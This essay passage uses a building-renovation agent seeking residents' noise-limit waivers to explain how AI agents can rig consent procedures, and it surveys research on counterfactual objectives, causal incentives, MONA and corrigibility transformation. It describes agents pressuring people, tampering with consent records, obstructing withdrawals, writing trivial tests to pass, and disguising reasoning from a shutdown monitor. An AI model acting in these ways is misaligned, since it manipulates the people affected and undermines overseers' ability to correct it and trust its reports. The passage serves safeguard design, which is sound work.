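- 40 + 0.4 × 30 = 52 if it asks neutrally
- 40 + 0.7 × 30 = 61 if it presses her.

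Pressing Ana is worth 9 points, so an agent that maximises value will press her unless doing so loses it more than 9 points. Nobody has to tell it which tactics to use, as an experiment cited in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) found with agents that had hidden objectives.

Training can also produce tactics that no designer would think to forbid. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to earn "love" reactions, which users tend to leave at the end of a conversation. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent to 2.8 per cent in the most heavily optimised version, which sometimes ended conversations for no reason.

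The designers could penalise the agent for pressuring people. If they catch it one time in ten, the penalty has to exceed 90 points to outweigh a gain of 9. If F2 were worth 1,000 points, the agent would gain 288 by pressuring people, and the penalty would have to exceed 2,880. The designers would also have to recognise every form of pressure. A better design would ensure that the agent gained nothing from a yes obtained by pressure.

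### Procedures that an agent can rig

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that are still learning their goal while they act on it. Their learning process takes the full history of the agent's actions and observations and gives a probability for each goal the agent might be meant to pursue. Since the agent's actions are part of that history, they can change what it "learns". A consent procedure works in much the same way, taking a history of messages and replies and deciding whether someone has lifted their limit. The paper isn't about consent, but its definitions need little translation:

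- A procedure is riggable if the agent can change the probability of a waiver by choosing what to do.
- It is unriggable if that probability stays the same whatever the agent does from any point onwards.
- It is uninfluenceable if the outcome depends only on facts outside the agent's control, which the agent can discover but not change.

Write μ for those facts and h for the history. An uninfluenceable procedure has a fixed rule η such that

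P(waiver | h) = Σ P(waiver | η, μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over all the possible facts. The agent's actions can affect only the last term, which is what the history reveals about the facts. The question to Ana is riggable, because the agent can move the probability from 0.4 to 0.7.

The paper's running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal and is worth 10 points, while medicine is worth 1. The equivalent in the flats example is a couple, Dina and Emil, who have each authorised the other to answer for both of them. The agent may ask either, and the first answer is final. As with Ana, a yes raises the value of the best plan from 40 to 70.

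| What the agent believes | Chance of a yes from Dina | Chance of a yes from Emil | The procedure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina would agree and Emil would refuse | 100% | 0% | riggable |
| Each is equally likely to agree or refuse, independently of the other | 50% | 50% | unriggable but influenceable |
| They share one view, equally likely to be yes or no | 50% | 50% | uninfluenceable |

In the riggable case, the agent asks Dina because she will say yes. This doesn't tell it what the couple want, just as the child doesn't learn about careers by choosing the parent who will say "banker". The agent will even waste effort to get the answer it prefers. If reaching Dina takes an extra day and takes a point off every plan, the agent still prefers 69 points with her yes to 40 with Emil's no. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can lead to this kind of waste. For some relabelling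 of the possible goals, the agent's best policy is certain to do worse than another policy on every one of those goals.

If the couple share the same view, it makes no difference whom the agent asks. If their views are independent, the agent can't make a yes more likely by its choice of whom to ask, but that choice still decides the result whenever they disagree. Suppose Dina would consent and Emil would refuse. The procedure records consent if the agent asks Dina and a refusal if it asks Emil, so no fact about the couple determines the result.

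### Why a constant average is not enough

An agent can exploit a procedure even when it can't change how often the procedure ends in a yes. In the paper's example, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in a chess game. Normally the agent scores a point if its own side wins, but before the toss it can swap the goals so that it scores if its own side loses. Each goal still has a 50 per cent chance, but the agent swaps them because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

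Something similar could happen in the flats. Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that a resident's bedroom is next to the wall it wants to drill. A resident who sleeps there will refuse a waiver, and one who sleeps elsewhere will agree, but the agent doesn't need a waiver from someone who will hear less than 10 hours of noise anyway. Asking honestly therefore gains the agent nothing. Now suppose it asks, "Do you want to keep your 10-hour limit?" and files every yes as a waiver. It still records a waiver half the time, so an auditor who checked only the percentage of waivers would notice nothing, but every waiver now comes from someone who sleeps beside the wall and wants to keep their limit. Each of those waivers is worth 30 points to the agent, so the reversed question is worth 15 on average.

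Armstrong and colleagues also prove that any unriggable process has the same expected results as some uninfluenceable one, provided that the set of possible worlds is large enough. But their construction doesn't always produce a usable process. When Dina and Emil both agree, it would give "yes" a weight of 150 per cent and "no" a weight of minus 50 per cent, which is algebraically valid but impossible in practice, because nobody can waive more than 100 per cent of a limit.

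### Counting the answer to a neutral question

The paper proposes basing the goal on what would have happened under a fixed policy. In its example, an agent is told to pursue a goal written in an envelope. The agent can't influence a goal that somebody wrote an hour ago, but if somebody will write it an hour from now, the agent can get there first and write its own. If the agent is instead told to pursue the goal that *would have been* in the envelope had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope.

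The designers could choose a fixed procedure for asking Ana, such as a one-page message that a clerk delivers on a Tuesday morning. The agent may then exceed her limit only if she would have said yes under that procedure. Pressing her no longer helps the agent, because the probability of that yes stays at 0.4 and the expected value stays at 52.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea on a twelve-square grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, and a parent on either side. Collecting the money scored 10 if banking was the right career, collecting the stethoscope scored 1 if medicine was, and each step subtracted 0.1. The counterfactual agent treated the mother's answer as correct, because its fixed policy was to go and ask her. The standard agent accepted the answer of whichever parent it reached first. Both agents' scores in the table are based on the mother's answer.

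| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Standard agent's score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, though it knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids both and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, equal chances | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, equal chances | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

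When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent knows this. But until it asks, it counts the two careers as equally likely and expects 4.9 points from the money, so it avoids asking. A renovation agent would avoid asking Ana for the same reason if her silence gave it any partial permission. Her limit therefore has to stay at 10 hours until she answers.

These are toy experiments, and the mother's answer was correct only because the researchers defined it as correct. The counterfactual agent in the top row scores 9.9 because it goes straight to the money without asking anybody. That is efficient for a child with a predictable mother, but an agent that treated consent the same way would start drilling because it knew Ana would have said yes, and hypothetical consent doesn't lift her limit.

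The designers can avoid this by having the clerk deliver the message before the agent has any contact with residents. Ana then gives a real answer that the agent had no part in. If she later hears the concrete breaker and says no, her refusal has to count, whatever she said on Tuesday. The designers also have to compare the agent's behaviour with a particular way of asking. They can't use the envelope's condition that nobody switched the agent on, because then nobody would have asked Ana anything.

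Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking". If the clerk's page is confusing, the agent has no reason to improve it, so somebody else needs the authority to do that.

### Separating the answer from the agent's score

A causal influence diagram shows an agent's decision, the things it affects and the agent's score as points joined by arrows. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to find control incentives, which exist when an agent can affect its score by way of some variable. They prove that, for a single decision, a diagram allows such an incentive only if arrows lead from the decision to the variable and from there to the score. The renovation has exactly that chain:

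wording of the request → Ana's answer → permitted plans → value of the plan.

The paper's example is a system that recommends posts and earns a point for each click. It has a reason to change users' opinions if that makes their clicks easier to predict. The proposed redesign instead scores the system on the clicks that a separate model of the user's original preferences predicts, so changing users' opinions doesn't raise its score.

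In the flats, the designers could use two programs. One would plan the building work and never write to residents. The other would write to residents, and its score would not include the value of the plan. The planning program should still respond to Ana's answer. Everitt and colleagues call this a response incentive and give the example of a system that ought to respond to its shutdown button.

The writing program still needs a goal. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) distinguishes an agent's reason to control something from its reason to get information from it. In the paper's example, an agent has a reason to change a person's physical activity, but it has a reason to change their step count or the firmware of their fitness tracker only to get information. Similarly, if the designers score the writing program on how well Ana understands both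 plans, it has a reason to help her give an informed answer, but no reason to get her to say yes. However, it may coach her on the test questions and neglect everything else.

These diagrams show whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and they are only as accurate as the designers' knowledge of what affects what. If the owner tries several writing programs and keeps the one that gets the most waivers, Ana's answer again affects the program's success, but the diagram doesn't show that link.

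If one agent has to do both jobs, the designers can change how they score it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a part of the world "delicate" if people can't easily say what it should be like and manipulating it could easily do damage. The agent gets credit for the effects of its actions, except those that pass through a delicate part. In Ana's case, the designers would score each request as though her answer were the one she would have given to a default request. Armstrong and colleagues' counterfactual method is a special case of this approach.

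In one of their examples, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and gets 10 points. An agent that treats the person's position as delicate takes the long path and gets 1 point, though it takes the short path if the person falls in for some other reason. That flexibility is useful when Ana changes her mind by herself. But if the agent accidentally pressured her, it would also act on the resulting consent, so her consent would still need a separate check.

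The researchers also simulated a recommender system and treated users' preferences as delicate. This slowed the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if its unintended effects are harmless. Unintended effects on consent are not harmless, because defaults and wording can change people's answers even when nobody means them to.

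The score also depends on what Ana would have said to a message she never received, which nobody can observe. The designers could send different wordings to randomly chosen residents and estimate the average effect of a single request. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't identify the effect when influence builds up over several exchanges, so the designers would need further assumptions or a simulation.

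### Recent methods for approval and withdrawal

An agent might also try to influence a person's answer long before it asks for consent, as when it moves the Slow plan's noise to Saturdays. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses such schemes by training an agent only on the reward for its next step. Long-term effects count only through an overseer, who rates how useful each step looks for the future. The renovation agent would then get no credit for Ana's later agreement, and it would be rewarded for moving the noise only if the overseer rated that step well.

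In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass. When trained with MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but much higher on a separate set of high-quality tests.

The method still leaves the agent a reason to sway the overseer within a single step, and it doesn't prevent flattery. The overseer also has to judge a message before Ana replies, because ratings that depend on results can bring back the long schemes. The agent may also perform worse, because it won't learn good plans that the overseer can't understand. For that reason, the researchers don't recommend the method for today's systems.

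Shortening an agent's horizon can even create a reason to influence people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of a recommender system that chooses clickbait when it looks only one step ahead, because clickbait earns more at first. A system that looks further ahead avoids clickbait because it makes users lose trust in the recommendations.

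Once F2 is under way, the agent has a different reason to influence Ana, because it loses value if she withdraws. If the designers fine it for ignoring withdrawals, it gains by making them hard to send. If they reward it for obeying them, it may gain by provoking them. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, found the same difficulty with agents that people want to shut down or correct. His solution first gives the agent a free way to refuse a correction. It then scores every action as though the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus δ if it accepts:

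score = value of the action if the agent refuses + δ if it accepts.

Since the agent gets the value of refusing either way, it has no reason to prevent the request, and the bonus gives it a reason to accept. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, this method does not reduce performance before a correction arrives. In his experiments, the method worked in small grid worlds, and adding a version of it to language models' prompts greatly reduced how often they disguised their reasoning from a monitor that could shut them down.

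For the renovation, the designers would score each day's work as though Ana would never withdraw. The agent would then gain nothing by hiding the withdrawal button. But it would also have no reason to prepare for a withdrawal, and might leave a wall open that takes six hours to make safe, so the earlier rule that the work must always be within two hours of a safe stopping point has to apply separately. Hudson also warns that the method doesn't discourage the agent from blocking requests when doing so wouldn't lower its score, so interfering with the button should always lower it.

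The agent's own statements also need protection, because it could skew its forecast of the noise. *Resist and Update* (2026) describes a method that holds parts of a language model's internal activity at the values they would have without the incentive. In tests on three families of models, this made the models' reports less sensitive to pressure while keeping them responsive to evidence. The method could help prevent a skewed forecast, but it doesn't protect Ana from pressure.

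### People and records outside the agent's control

Some safeguards don't depend on the agent's training. The simplest is to have somebody else ask for the waivers. The asker should receive a flat fee, because a fee for each yes would create the same incentive to influence residents that the agent had. The agent should also hand over its plans, including the details of Slow, before the asker contacts anyone. At £40 a visit, asking 200 residents would cost £8,000. That is a lot for minor repairs but reasonable when hammering in the piles would save the owner £100,000. The asker will know less about drilling than the agent, so the agent could answer residents' questions in writing, with every answer visible to all residents.

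Fixing the wording in advance stops the agent from choosing whichever version gets the most waivers. But a completely fixed message can't mention Ana's Saturday lessons, so it needs blanks for the hours, the dates and any times that a resident has said matter to her. The agent could still skew the figures it puts in the blanks. The designers should keep its forecasts, compare them with the noise people hear, and score the agent on accuracy.

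No fixed wording is perfectly neutral. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people's stated preferences depend on the order of the questions and on whether they have to choose, rate or price the options, and concludes that asking about a preference is itself an intervention. Designers can at most have someone with no stake in the answer choose the wording before anyone knows which plan it will help.

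The safeguard suggested earlier, a wait of a few days before residents confirm, reduces what an agent gains by pressing them. Suppose half of the extra yeses that came from pressing disappear in that time. Pressing then gets a lasting yes with probability 0.55, and its advantage over asking neutrally falls from 9 points to 4.5. If the wait lowers the value of F2 by 2 points, an agent that asks neutrally loses 0.8 points on average. Some willing residents will also forget to confirm.

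An agent that could write to the record of consents could enter a yes for Ana without pressing her. It would then be certain of 70 points, 18 more than it expects from asking a neutral question. Her answer should therefore go straight to a record that the agent can read but not change. Because the agent can't correct mistakes in that record, residents need a person they can phone.

*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) lists other organisational measures, such as logging what a system says to people, having humans review its output for manipulation in sensitive settings, and collecting complaints. It also calls for attention to differences in power, knowledge and vulnerability. Logs and reviews make it easier to catch an agent that presses people for consent, but they don't remove what the agent gains by doing so.

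A comparison between residents could detect more. Suppose the asker approaches 50 randomly chosen residents with the fixed message while the agent approaches another 50 in its own way. If 40 per cent of the asker's group agree and 70 per cent of the agent's, the gap is far larger than chance would normally produce. It shows that the agent changed people's answers, but it may have done so simply by explaining the plans better.

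### Telling explanation from pressure

Suppose Ana misread the message and thinks F2 means 80 hours of noise. The agent points out that it means 18, and she then consents. A method that ignores all of the agent's influence on her answer would ignore this correction too. And if the method uses her answer to a bare notice, and a recording of the breaker would change that answer from yes to no, the agent has no reason to play the recording. The fixed procedure therefore has to include the explanation, the recording and a chance to ask questions.

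That still leaves open which changes of mind the procedure should allow. Carroll and colleagues model a person whose preferences, beliefs and emotions change over time. They define an AI system's influence as any difference between how the person changes and how they would have changed if the system had done nothing. They compare eight objectives for such a system and find fault with all of them. If the system serves the preferences a person ends up with, it gains by changing them to ones that are easy to satisfy. If it serves the preferences the person started with, it may hold them to views they would have outgrown. If the designers forbid all influence, doing nothing is often the system's best option.

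In one of their examples, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He initially rates this influence at −100, but once converted he rates each further dose at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them will convert him if it looks more than two steps ahead. Bob's later approval can't justify converting him, and by the same reasoning, Ana's satisfaction with F2 can't show that the agent asked her fairly.

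Carroll and colleagues' most cautious objective permits influence only if every version of the person that the system could bring about prefers the result to the system doing nothing. This would protect Bob, since his original self objects. But the Ana who thinks F2 means 80 hours also gets a veto, so the rule may forbid the agent from correcting her. The designers could give a veto only to versions of Ana who know the main facts about both plans. They would have to decide which facts those are, but they already have to do that to write the message.

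They can't make this decision from the mathematics alone. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure as Bob's can make the influence seem desirable. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that tells someone to stand up. The agent may be helping them if it does so because their vital signs suggest a health risk, but exploiting them if it does so because an insurer wants them to comply with its rules.

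Two popular tests are also incomplete. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which appeals to reasons and evidence, from manipulation, which deliberately undermines honesty, transparency or autonomy. This distinction rules out lying to Ana but not overwhelming her with accurate arguments for one side. The second test rules out hidden influence. It misses open nagging, and *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that it also rules out some legitimate influence.

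As a more practical check, the designers could have the agent draft the message to Ana twice, once when it gains 30 points from a yes and once when it gains 30 points from a no. Anything that appears in both drafts is unlikely to be there just to sway her. But each draft may also include an important fact that the other leaves out, such as the early finish or the noise on Saturdays. A person with no stake in the answer would have to go through the differences and keep the facts that Ana needs.

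This would be better at catching slanted selection than at catching a persuasive tone, and a capable agent might recognise which draft the designers meant to send. A non-waivable limit is still the safer protection where someone could lose her hearing because her consent was wrongly obtained.
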